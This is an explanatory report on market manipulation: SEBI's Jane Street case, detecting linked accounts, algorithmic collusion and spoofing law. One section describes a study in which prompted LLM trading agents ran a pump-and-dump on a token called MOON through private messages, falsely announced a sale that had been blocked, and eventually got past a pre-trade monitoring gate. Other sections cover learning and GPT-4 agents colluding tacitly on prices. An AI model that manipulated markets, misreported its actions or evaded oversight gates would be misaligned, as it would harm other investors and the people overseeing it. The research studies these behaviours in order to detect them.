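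SEBI alleges that Jane Street followed this pattern on 15 days. On three other days, the firm allegedly pushed the index in the last hour of trading to change what its options paid, which SEBI calls "extended marking the close". On 10 July 2024, according to extracts from the order published by TaxTMI (2025), Jane Street sold ₹28 billion of shares and futures in that hour while holding bearish options equivalent to ₹442 billion.

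### How SEBI pieced the case together

SEBI began examining Jane Street's trading after the press reported in April 2024 on a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused the investment firm Millennium of using its secret strategy for trading Indian options. SEBI also asked the exchange to examine the trading. In February 2025 a SEBI team concluded that Jane Street appeared to be breaking the rules, and the exchange sent the firm a warning letter. SEBI alleges that Jane Street nevertheless marked the close on three more days that May, this time in options on the broader Nifty index.

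Jane Street traded in India through four companies. The table shows their main profits and losses from January 2023 to March 2025, in billions of rupees.

| Company | Index options | Stock futures | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street Singapore | +314.2 | −65.4 | 0 |
| Jane Street Asia Trading | +76.5 | −6.7 | −0.01 |
| JSI Investments | +43.9 | 0 | −2.9 |
| JSI2 Investments | −1.7 | 0 | 0 |

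The group made ₹365 billion across all products, or about $4.3 billion according to Fortune (2025). India does not let foreign portfolio investors buy and sell the same shares within a day. JSI Investments, an Indian company, could do so, and it made the share trades that lost money. SEBI suspects the group used the company to get around the restriction.

To choose days for close study, SEBI ranked them by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options and took the top 30. Nineteen were expiry days. SEBI narrowed these to 17 through minute-by-minute analysis and added one day from its preliminary review. This is a sensible way to find suspicious trading, but it leaves out days when the firm may have traded the same way and lost money. SEBI would need to examine every expiry day to know how reliably the pattern made money.

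SEBI also tried to measure how far Jane Street had pushed prices. It compared the price of each trade with the price of the previous trade, then added up the differences separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. For ICICI Bank's shares on the morning of 17 January, Jane Street's total was +₹1,652.85 and everyone else's was −₹1,659.30. The share price fell by ₹6.45, the sum of the two totals.

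These totals are easy to misread, since the share cost only about ₹990. Suppose a buyer pays the lowest offer of ₹101, another trader sells at the highest bid of ₹100, and this happens 1,000 times. SEBI's method would attribute a rise of about ₹1,000 to the buyer even though the market had not moved. The figures are good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but they do not show how much lower the price would have been without its buying.

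The first eight minutes of trading may be better evidence. Jane Street bought ₹5.7 billion of shares and futures in six large banks, and the index rose 1.3%. Other buyers could have contributed to the rise, particularly after the sharp fall at the opening.

### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street describes its trading as legitimate arbitrage, according to Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation*. Arbitrage means profiting from a price difference between assets that should be worth the same. *Sebi's Jane Street order* (Mukherjee, 2025) explains how this could apply to 17 January. Bank shares had fallen at the opening, but option prices implied a higher level for the index. An arbitrageur could buy the cheap shares, bet against the index through the expensive options, and reverse both trades when the gap closed.

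The alleged manipulation involves the same steps as pure arbitrage, but the sizes of the trades are hard to explain that way. An arbitrageur would normally keep the two sides roughly equal, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. Jane Street's options position was 7.3 times as large as its purchases of shares and futures. Arbitrage could therefore explain about ₹44 billion of the ₹321 billion position, and the rest was a bet that the index would fall. Such bets are legal, but Jane Street's buying would have let it place this one at better prices.

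The firm also told SEBI that some of its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta", meaning to reduce its exposure to index movements. Buying shares in the morning did offset part of the bearish options position. But selling them in the afternoon removed that protection, and the options exposure peaked at 13:53, about two hours after the selling began.

Global Trading also reports a test suggested by Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, which involves imagining the same strategy at a hundredth of the size. In the invented example, buying ten baskets would barely move the index, so the trader would pay about $50 for each put, sell it for about the same price and make nothing. A genuine price gap would still be profitable at that scale. But to apply the test to Jane Street, SEBI would need to estimate what prices would have been without the firm's trades, which is much of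 what the two sides disagree about.

Jane Street's lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that shares in the index had risen while the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). SEBI's own totals for the last hour of 10 July 2024 give this some support, with Jane Street pushing the index down by 1,109 points and everyone else pushing it up by 1,183, a net rise. This does not clear the firm, because the index might have risen further without the sales, but it weakens any claim that its selling simply drove the index down.

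SEBI ordered Jane Street to hand over ₹48.4 billion in alleged unlawful gains and barred it from trading. The regulator did not deduct the ₹2 billion that the firm lost on bank shares and futures over the 15 days. Deducting that loss would have reduced the sum by about 4%. SEBI treated the trades as one scheme when deciding whether they were manipulative, but counted only the profitable side when calculating the gain.

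Jane Street deposited the money on 14 July 2025, and SEBI lifted the ban a week later (Kansal, *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, 2025). Exchanges had to keep monitoring the group's positions (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI directions in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025). The firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

Jane Street argues in its appeal that earlier surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). It has asked for full order logs, including the names of the traders on the other side. SEBI answered that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). SEBI also considers the names irrelevant because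 it does not allege collusion with those traders. The tribunal reserved its decision on the request on 21 October 2026 (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). SEBI said its investigation was continuing.

### Linking accounts to one another

SEBI could easily link Jane Street's four companies because the firm had not hidden the connections. SEBI first identified the group's companies from the janestreet.com email domain they gave when opening their trading accounts. JSI Investments' financial statements listed its parent companies and its sister company in Singapore. JSI2's founding document listed JSI as its owner. The fourth company appeared in a public filing on FINRA's website in the United States.

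Smaller operators may split a scheme between companies whose names suggest no connection. In September 2026 SEBI accused two related companies of distorting futures prices by trading alternately and of profiting from options on the same relatively illiquid stocks. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026) identifies them as the broker Prrsaar Sampada and a company called Chaubara Eats. Aseem Juneja's blog post *SEBI Catches India's "Jane Street"* (2026) describes them as linked by family and puts their gains at about ₹281 million over 23 trading days. When two accounts take turns, each account's record may contain only half of the pattern.

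If ownership records don't link the accounts, investigators can trace deposits and withdrawals. Two accounts that receive deposits from the same bank account, or send their profits to the same person, are probably related. Brokers' login records may also show that both customers used the same phone, computer or internet connection. None of this is conclusive, because a married couple can share a laptop and a bank account while trading independently, and everyone in an office may use the same internet connection.

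Timing can provide further evidence. The Indian trading day lasts 22,500 seconds. If two unrelated accounts each traded in 150 of those seconds, chosen at random, they would be expected to coincide about once:

150 × 150 / 22,500 = 1

Sixty coincidences would be remarkable by this standard. But honest traders also trade at the same time when news arrives or the market opens, so an investigator should compare the two accounts with others that traded during the same busy periods.

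Searching a whole market for linked accounts creates an even worse false-alert problem than checking accounts individually. The 1.6 million people and firms that traded Bank Nifty options on 17 January 2024 form about 1.3 trillion possible pairs. If only one unrelated pair in a million looked linked by chance, the search would produce 1.3 million false links. Comparing one suspicious account with all the others would produce fewer than two. This is a good reason to look for suspicious trades before looking for partners, although that approach can miss schemes in which no single account looks suspicious.

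### Who can see the whole scheme

SEBI was unusually well placed to detect the alleged Jane Street scheme, because it oversees shares, futures and options, and the trading took place on one exchange that could supply records for all three. But SEBI began its examination more than a year after the first trading it later studied, and only because of a lawsuit in another country.

American regulators would have to combine more sources. The SEC oversees shares and options on share indexes, but the CFTC oversees index futures, which are missing from the Consolidated Audit Trail. Futures made up 58% of Jane Street's purchases on the morning of 17 January. The two agencies can share evidence, but somebody first has to realise that trades in one agency's markets might explain trades in the other's.

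The same difficulty arises across borders. Most major securities regulators have signed an information-sharing agreement through IOSCO, their international association. It lets one regulator ask another for records of trades, bank transfers and the people who ultimately own an account. Many exchanges also share information through the Intermarket Surveillance Group. These arrangements help investigators who already have a suspect, but they do not automatically combine every country's orders into one record that a detector could search for suspects.

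Suppose the shares in the invented example trade in one country and the options in another. Either country's regulator would be suspicious if it could see both sets of trades. But the first sees only a trader losing $60,000 on shares, which gives it little reason to ask the other regulator for help. The second sees a profitable options bet and may not know that the same trader moved the index.

Borders also make it harder to recover money. SEBI justified seizing the alleged gains before finishing its investigation partly by arguing that foreign investors can freely take their profits out of India.

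### Ten agents and a token called MOON

When language-model agents trade, part of a scheme may consist of messages, which an ordinary order record leaves out. A check on individual trades can therefore miss a great deal, as an exchange built by Li and colleagues shows. It had ten agents, all running on the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the manipulative roles assigned by prompts. The agents included a wealthy investor, a promoter, an insider, a market maker and three retail traders. They could trade, send public or private messages, and launch tokens whose prices depended on the agents' own trading.

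The researchers ran the market eight times, for 72 rounds each. In four of the runs, a pre-trade gate examined every financial request and could allow it, flag it but let it through, or block it. The gate used a set of rules and another language model. It had access to the requesting agent's memory and up to five of the agent's recently sent messages, but not to messages the agent had received or to the wider conversation among the other agents.

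Of 5,435 requests, the gate classified 2,878 as possible manipulation and blocked 503 of them.

| The gate's classification | Requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | 452 | 45.8% |
| Exploiting thin liquidity | 509 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messaging | 156 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading | 745 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing | 41 | 0% |
| Trading ahead of others | 14 | 0% |

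These percentages suggest that the gate was more likely to block a direct attempt to sell a promoted token than a request whose meaning depended on other agents. They are not detection rates, however, because the gate itself categorized each request. Even a perfect classifier would struggle to detect coordination if it could not read both sides of an agreement.

In one scheme that Li and colleagues reconstructed, the wealthy investor launched a token called MOON in the first round, kept 35 million MOON and privately asked the promoter to create "community momentum". In the second round, the promoter bought some MOON and publicly predicted that its price would rise three- to fivefold, while privately planning to sell in round five. A retail trader bought 1.8 million MOON, citing the promoter's analysis, and the gate allowed the purchase.

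Both organisers tried to sell in round three. The gate blocked them, but the wealthy investor announced that its sale had gone through. The gate blocked it again in each of rounds 49 to 52. In round 53 the gate classified the investor's request differently and only flagged it. By the end of that round the investor's 35 million MOON were gone and its cash had risen by about $17,000.

A reviewer who saw only the last request would know only that an agent wanted to sell a token. The messages show the plan to promote it, the account balances show who held it, and the blocked requests show how long the investor had been trying to sell. Even a record of the final five rounds would omit the promotion, which happened about 50 rounds earlier.

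To avoid reading too much into such a story, Li and colleagues set three levels of evidence:

- An attempt pattern, in which messages or requests fit a scheme.
- A state-linked pattern, in which holdings or balances also changed as the scheme would require.
- A consequential pattern, in which the records also show that the scheme cost somebody money or made it harder for them to sell.

Each kind of manipulation had its own rules. Activity counted as a pump-and-dump only if it included control of the token, promotion of it, a purchase by someone else and a later attempt to sell, so a single enthusiastic message or sale was not enough.

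The MOON scheme reached the second level. The retail trader's cash fell by about $4,000 in the round when it bought and rose by about $4,100 in the next, when it sold half its holding. It had apparently recovered its money long before the organiser sold, so we cannot conclude from the records that it was a victim.

SEBI has detailed records of Jane Street's trades and positions, but the firm disputes that those trades moved the index in its favour. If they did not, the options traders on the other side lost money on an ordinary bet, not because of manipulation.

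The experiment has considerable limits. It used one model, two historical price paths and eight runs, and the prompts suggested the name MOON. The records also didn't confirm that messages had arrived, and they had no identifier linking each request to the resulting trade. Li and colleagues could match the flagged request in round 53 with the change in the investor's balance only because both happened in the same round.

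The gate may still have helped. On the rising price path, the wealthy investor gained 5.2% and 8.5% in the two runs with the gate, compared with 28.0% and 65.1% in the two without it. Four runs are too few to show that the gate caused the difference, especially since other agents' results varied greatly between runs.

Li and colleagues suggest that blocked requests should stay on the record and inform later decisions. By round 53 the gate had blocked the investor's attempts to sell MOON at least five times, which would have been a good reason to examine the next attempt more closely. They also warn against treating every flag as proof of misconduct, because an honest agent that triggered a few false alerts could find it increasingly hard to trade.

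## Trading agents that coordinate without an agreement

The agents in the MOON scheme planned in private messages, which an investigator could read afterwards. But learning traders can come to act together in ways that keep profits above the competitive level, without any communication or agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. It doesn't require false orders, so a spoofing detector wouldn't detect it.

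### Why trading less can pay more

Suppose a share trades at $10.00, and only traders A and B know it is worth $11.20. In this simplified market, each share they buy raises the price by a tenth of a cent, and both pay the final price.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $10.80 | $160 | $160 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $10.60 | $180 | $180 |
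| Only B holds back | 450 | 300 | $10.75 | $202.50 | $135 |

When A and B each buy 400 shares, neither can make more by changing only its own order. If both bought 300, each would make $20 more, but A could then gain another $22.50 at B's expense by buying 450 instead.

The threat of punishment can remove this temptation. B can tell from the price of $10.75 that A bought too much, and can go back to buying 400 shares. Each round of competition then costs A $20 compared with holding back. It would take two such rounds to cancel A's gain.

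### Two routes to higher profits

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether programs would discover this restraint by themselves. Two programs in their simulated market knew each asset's true value. A "noise trader" bought or sold at random, and a group of investors ignored news and bought more when the price was low. A market maker set one price per round, after which the asset expired and a new one replaced it.

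Both programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. Each kept only the last round's price and asset value in memory and had no information about the other program. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, continuing each session until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

They scored collusion by comparing the programs' profits with two benchmarks:

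score = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the programs earned as much as a perfect cartel.

In a market with little random trading, the programs scored about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than competitors would have. To find out why, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order that moved the price against the programs. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on later trading. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts each time. The programs had evidently learned to punish price moves beyond a threshold. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the score fell to zero.

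Early in training, while both programs acted mostly at random, large orders earned the most. Once both regularly placed large orders, their profits fell and so did their estimates of what large orders would earn. Their occasional experiments then showed that small orders did well after the price had moved only moderately, while large orders remained the better choice after a strong move. Two programs that follow this pattern will punish each other's deviations, although neither reasons about threats or has any concept of punishment.

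When random trading was heavy, the price no longer revealed what the other program had done. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason. Suppose a large order really earns $160 on average and a small one earns $150. If a run of bad luck lowers a program's estimate for the large order to $140, it switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so the error persists. If good luck had raised the estimate to $180, the program would have kept placing large orders and soon corrected the error. Luck affects the profit on large orders more, so both programs tend to abandon them, and each earns more because the other places small orders.

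Dou and colleagues call the punishment route "artificial intelligence" and the learning-bias route "artificial stupidity". Other investors paid for the extra profits in both cases, and prices reflected the assets' true value less accurately. Limiting the programs' memory could prevent punishment but make the learning bias worse. Adding more informed traders generally reduced collusion by either route.

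The researchers restricted the programs to 15 order sizes, from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. In the invented example, this range would be 290 to 410 shares, and two programs choosing from it at random would score about 0.7. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the programs learned to hold back. The punishment tests are much stronger evidence that they did so in the market with little random trading. The evidence for the learning bias is weaker, although profits in the noisiest market were closer to a cartel's than random choices would have produced.

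Real firms also could not wait 20 million rounds for a trading program to learn by losing money, but they could train the program in a simulator first, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do.

### Building a bubble together

These programs reacted to past results without forecasting how their trades would affect later prices. In a follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the same economists study programs that can plan ahead. Their market includes investors who buy because the price is rising, and arbitrageurs with a limited ability to correct the price.

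*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how the planning programs buy together when an asset's value rises, pushing the price above that value. They then sell gradually as the price returns to it, and profit at the expense of the investors who followed the trend. The simpler programs do not do this. The scheme resembles a pump-and-dump, except that the rising price attracts buyers without any promotion.

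Goldstein argues that such experiments are a good guide to real markets because the programs, unlike human subjects, cannot detect whether they are in a laboratory. But as with Byrd's spoofers, the outcome also depends on the other traders. If real trend-followers stopped buying after a few losses, or arbitrageurs had more money, the same programs might have nothing to exploit.

### Language models that set prices

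Language models may not need millions of rounds to reach a similar outcome. In an earlier study, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 repeatedly set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although they were not instructed to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the prices substantially. The researchers also found that the agents' concern about starting a price war helped keep prices high.

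An operator could therefore change how competitively its agent behaves by rewriting an apparently harmless sentence. These agents sold products, not shares, but a market maker faces a similar choice when deciding how wide a spread to quote.

Later work suggests that collusion is less stable when the participants differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that it weakened when pricing agents differed in patience or access to data. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) found, in a theoretical model, that a single human who set prices independently could be enough to bring prices down. Experiments that pair identical agents may therefore overstate the risk of collusion in a mixed market.

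### Why the law struggles

Under American cartel law, investigators look for an agreement between competitors, which they usually prove with messages, meetings or other signs of a shared plan. They focus on this, Goldstein explains, because people find it hard to sustain collusion without communicating. The learning traders sustained it without communicating, so investigators would find no agreement.

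Manipulation law does not fill the gap. The American intent tests fail because nobody planned the result, as was also true of the program that learned to spoof. A regulator could argue under Europe's Article 12 that the colluding programs in the first experiment kept the price at an abnormal level, but they did so by buying fewer shares than they profitably could have, and traders generally have no duty to act on everything they know.

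The planning programs would be easier to pursue under Article 12, because their buying pushes the price away from the asset's value and gives others a misleading signal of demand.

Some critics think the law is right to leave such behaviour alone. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", especially for the learning bias, which amounts to two programs making the same mistake. But other investors still lose money, and lawmakers could address that loss without alleging conspiracy, for example by requiring firms to test and correct their programs.

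### What a regulator could test

The simplest screen compares prices or spreads with a competitive benchmark. A researcher running a simulation can calculate what competing traders would have earned, but a regulator has to estimate it from traders' costs, risks and information. A modest error in that estimate could hide the whole effect of collusion, which in the invented example changes the price by only 20 cents, from $10.80 to $10.60. A spread can also be wide for legitimate reasons, such as a market maker's fear of trading with somebody better informed.

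The pattern of prices is sometimes more revealing than their level. Dou and colleagues cite 1994 research by Christie and Schultz, who noticed that market makers in many Nasdaq shares avoided quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Costs alone could not easily explain the missing quotes, but a shared habit might.

A regulator could also observe how traders respond when one of them departs from the usual pattern. It could look for natural disturbances, such as a new competitor or an unusually large random order, or arrange for a firm to trade more aggressively for a short time. An arranged test in a live market would affect real investors, and both methods require enough repetitions to separate the response from ordinary noise. A response also does not prove collusion, since a trader who sees the price jump may reasonably suspect news, and a shop may match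 a rival's discount in order to compete.

A regulator could test copies of the programs without disturbing the market. It would need the exact version of each program, including everything the program had learned, any instructions given to it, and a realistic simulator. The regulator could then force one copy to place larger orders, first for one round and then for many. The results below follow from the invented example and the two routes above.

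| When one copy trades more | Competition | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its profit in the first round | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| The other copy's response | None | Trades more | None |
| Its profit if it continues | Stays lower | Falls below the original level | Stays higher |

The copies must not learn during this test, or their responses could change. The regulator could also remove the last price from their memory, as Dou and colleagues did, to check whether their restraint depends on watching each other.

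Even this test cannot always distinguish the learning bias from honest caution. Two firms may place small orders because each has independently set a strict limit on losses. Copies of their programs could also earn more by trading more, and would not punish each other. Similar training data or software from the same supplier could produce the same result. The regulator would have to find out why each program trades so little, and might still conclude that neither firm had done anything punishable.

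### Acting alike without colluding

Herding occurs when traders react in the same way to the same input. Suppose ten funds use the same model and hold the same shares. When bad news arrives, all ten sell, and the price falls much further than the news justifies. Each fund gets a worse price because the others sold too, whereas colluding traders earn more because the others trade less aggressively.

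A regulator could tell herding from collusion by giving one copy of a trading agent different news while leaving the other copies' orders unchanged. A herding agent would respond to the news. An agent that colludes through punishment would also respond to price changes caused by the other agents, even if the news stayed the same.

The Bank of England has become more vocal about herding. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, said he expected firms to converge on the most successful type of model, leaving little financial incentive to fund alternatives. On this view, human traders' limitations may help keep markets stable, because people who overlook different things make different trades. In October 2025, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall saw no such risk to the whole financial system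 at the time.

The warnings became stronger in 2026. In June, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all responded the same way to one signal, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

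The committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited that month. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of the financial firms that completed the full survey by the Bank and the FCA had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they do not show how many agents trade.

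Counting the AI models in use would not show whether AI traders will move together. Different models can sell at the same moment if their operators all require them to cut their losses once a price has fallen 5%. Two copies of one model may also act differently if they have different instructions, and firms differ in their clients, holdings, data and goals. Sceptics therefore think AI traders will remain diverse enough to avoid moving together. Hall accepted in 2024 that they might create a new but equally diverse market, although he thought it unlikely.

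The Bank is studying the problem with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which places AI portfolio managers in simulated markets. A simulation like this would need to vary the agents' loss limits and holdings as well as their models to show which kind of diversity matters.

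## Proving intent when a program placed the orders

Colluding programs can cost other investors money without anyone having agreed to anything. A program that learns to spoof on its own causes a similar problem, because spoofing under American law requires that somebody placed the orders intending to cancel them. Prosecutors have proved that intent against a trader who used a program, but he had commissioned the program to spoof.

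### The Coscia case

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park and ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011. The case against him, filed in 2014, was the first federal prosecution for spoofing, according to the former prosecutor Elisha Kobre. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the convictions and a three-year prison sentence in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

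One sequence in copper futures shows how the programs worked. Coscia offered five contracts slightly above the market price, then entered large bids at three rising prices, the last of them one price step below his offer. The five contracts sold. He then bid for five contracts one step lower, offered 184 contracts to push the price down, bought his five and cancelled the large offers. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Over the ten weeks Coscia entered more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 per large order.

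The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

- A set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds.
- Another trader had filled part of the large orders.
- The small order had traded in full.

The second condition, a partial fill, is the most revealing. A trader who really wants to buy 50 contracts is pleased when somebody sells the first five, but Coscia's program withdrew its large orders when this happened. It did not do the same with the small orders. When CFTC lawyers asked Coscia why, he said that was just how it was programmed.

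Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms.

The trading record matched the design:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
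| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-speed traders' large orders |

Coscia's average order was also about 16 times as large as his average trade. For other traders the figure ranged from 0.9 to 2.6. (This compares sizes, unlike the order-to-trade ratio described earlier.)

Coscia also accounted for 96% of all order cancellations in Brent crude oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange while he used the programs there. A legitimate market maker could also dominate cancellations in a market where few others post orders, so the difference in cancellation rates between his large and small orders is better evidence. Both came from the same trader in the same weeks, so a general habit of cancelling cannot explain the difference. The exchange's compliance director testified that traders usually place orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the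 only trader the director's team had looked at in that period whose large and small orders had completely different rates.

### How the court distinguished ordinary conditional orders

Coscia argued that high-speed traders cancel 98% of their orders and that the law gave no way to tell his cancellations from theirs. He also pointed to lawful orders that come with conditions, such as stop-loss orders, which sell once the price reaches a certain level, and fill-or-kill orders, which are canceled unless they trade in full at once.

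The Seventh Circuit answered that traders design orders such as fill-or-kill orders to trade if certain events occur, whereas Coscia never intended his large orders to trade. His orders had conditions too, but his program cancelled the large orders when they began to trade, while a fill-or-kill order is cancelled when it fails to trade. The program's timer cancelled any large orders that remained untouched, so they could be filled only if another trader acted before the program cancelled them.

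Other traders sometimes filled Coscia's orders before his program cancelled them, and he argued that orders anyone could trade against could not be fraudulent. The court replied that he was confusing illusory orders with an illusion of market movement. His orders were real, but they gave other traders a false impression of demand.

Two former JPMorgan precious-metals traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, made a subtler argument in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025). They said that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel, and that the evidence showed at most a plan to cancel if their order on the other side traded. The court replied that waiting for the genuine order to trade is the purpose of spoofing. The court measures intent when the trader places the order. A trader who is willing at that moment to trade if some condition is met does not intend to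 cancel.

Suppose a learning program cancels most of its large bids but keeps some when it predicts that owning the shares will be profitable. Its operator could argue that every bid was a conditional attempt to buy, even if the bids misled other traders.

### Convictions without a program

Most of the later prosecutions concerned people who entered orders by hand, so there was no code to examine. Prosecutors relied on the trading record and on what the traders had said.

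The defendants in the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. John Pacilio* (2023) were two Bank of America traders. They sometimes worked together, with one placing a genuine order while the other flooded the opposite side of the order book with false ones. The court held that an order implies an intention to trade, so placing one with a hidden plan to cancel it is a misleading half-truth and can be fraud. The jury had convicted Pacilio of fraud but acquitted him of the separate spoofing charge.

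In Smith's case, an expert studied 100 trading episodes. Other traders had filled 0.18% of the contracts in Smith's suspected spoof orders and 79.11% of those in his genuine ones. For Nowak the figures were 0.22% and 90.11%. Three former colleagues who admitted to spoofing testified against both men. One recalled Smith explaining that "size moves the market", and another had seen him throw his glasses at the screen when somebody traded against a spoof order. Even with this evidence, the jury deliberated for a week and then told the judge it was deadlocked, though it eventually convicted them both.

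The Seventh Circuit again held that spoofing is fraud. The law firm Quinn Emanuel says this reasoning may be oversimplified, because anyone who traded against a spoof order would have received a binding contract. Traders who filled the genuine orders also got the metal contracts they had agreed to buy or sell. But they agreed to the price after seeing false evidence of supply or demand, and the court considered that enough for fraud.

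Treating spoofing as fraud gives prosecutors more charges to choose from, but to win a fraud conviction they must still prove intent to defraud.

### How far a toolmaker is responsible

If a trader uses someone else's software to spoof, the developer may also be liable. Prosecutors pursued such a case against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, built a custom tool for the British trader Navinder Sarao. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and prosecutors linked his trading to the 2010 flash crash.

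The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) describes the tool's "Back-of-Book" function, which kept Sarao's orders behind all others at the same price, where they were least likely to trade, and cancelled them as soon as anyone filled part of them. This cancellation rule was much like the second condition in Coscia's programs.

Thakkar said the tool had lawful uses, such as creating a type of order that some exchanges did not offer. His lawyer compared him to a phone salesman whose customer later uses the phone in a drug deal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, Thakkar earned $24,000 for software that Sarao used to make more than $13 million.

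The judge dismissed the conspiracy charge during the trial because prosecutors had not shown an agreement between Thakkar and Sarao, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) explains. He had also refused to tell jurors that they could convict Thakkar for deliberately ignoring a high probability that Sarao would spoof. The jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal on the remaining charges, and the government dropped the case.

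The CFTC had more success with a civil case. It agreed to dismiss its claims against Thakkar personally, according to Rosen (2020), but his company accepted a penalty and repayment totalling $72,600 and a two-year ban on programming for traders in CFTC-regulated markets. According to the settlement order, the company knew what Sarao planned, though no jury tested that finding.

Regulators still bring cases against engineers who don't trade. Baker Botts' *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit and Aiding-and-Abetting Claims* describes the CFTC's April 2026 settlement with the former head of engineering at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in a fraud case that did not involve spoofing.

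A company that sells a general learning program is less closely connected to the offence than Thakkar was. Its product has no function for avoiding trades, and the company may never find out what the program learned from a customer's data. That would change if the customer explained a plan to spoof and the company helped anyway.

### What is missing when the strategy was learned

The evidence in these cases comes from the design of the trading system, the instructions or remarks of the people involved, and the trading record. The table compares it with the evidence that a learning trader like Byrd's might leave.

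| Evidence | Coscia's programs | Smith's manual trading | A learned spoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Three written cancellation conditions | No program | No written rule for cancelling |
| Instructions and remarks | Request for a "decoy" | Remarks and chats with colleagues | "Maximise profit" |
| Large or false orders filled | 0.08% | 0.18% | Could be just as low |
| Small or genuine orders filled | 35.61% | 79.11% | Could be just as high |

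When a program has learned to spoof, the trading record is the only evidence left. Fill rates helped jurors infer what Coscia had intended, but here they show what the program does, which perhaps nobody at the firm wanted or expected. The program itself can't violate the ban on spoofing, because the ban applies to persons.

The CFTC's 2013 guidance leaves little room to extend the spoofing ban, because recklessness is not enough to violate it. A firm that deploys a learning program without testing it for spoofing would therefore not count as a spoofer under the guidance. To identify spoofing, the agency examines the market context and a trader's pattern of orders, including how often they fill. An order can still be spoofing even if others had a chance to trade against it.

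An investigator could recover some of the missing design evidence by running a copy of the program in a simulated market, having it place a large bid, and changing one condition at a time. If the copy withdraws the bid whenever somebody fills the first 100 shares, even though the price and news have not changed, it is following something like Coscia's second condition. An honest market maker might also withdraw, because a sale can signal that the price is about to fall, so the investigator would also need to check whether the program reacts the same way when its small orders begin to fill.

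These tests could show what the large bids are for, but not that a person chose that purpose. If the firm's compliance staff identified the pattern on Monday and the traders left the program running on Tuesday, a prosecutor could argue that Tuesday's false bids were intentional. A court would still have to decide whether knowing that a program will cancel its bids is the same as intending it to.

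### What could replace intent

Legal scholars saw this problem before trading programs that learn were common. Yadav, in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2015), argued that intent, negligence and strict liability all fit algorithmic trading poorly. Fletcher, in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), argued that existing law does not credibly deter manipulation by algorithms, partly because it depends heavily on a trader's state of mind.

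Azzutti divides manipulation involving AI into four scenarios: the AI is the victim, it causes unintended consequences, a person consciously misuses it, or it engages in misconduct by itself. An intent test works well when a person misuses the program, but is much harder to apply when the consequences are unintended or the AI acts by itself.

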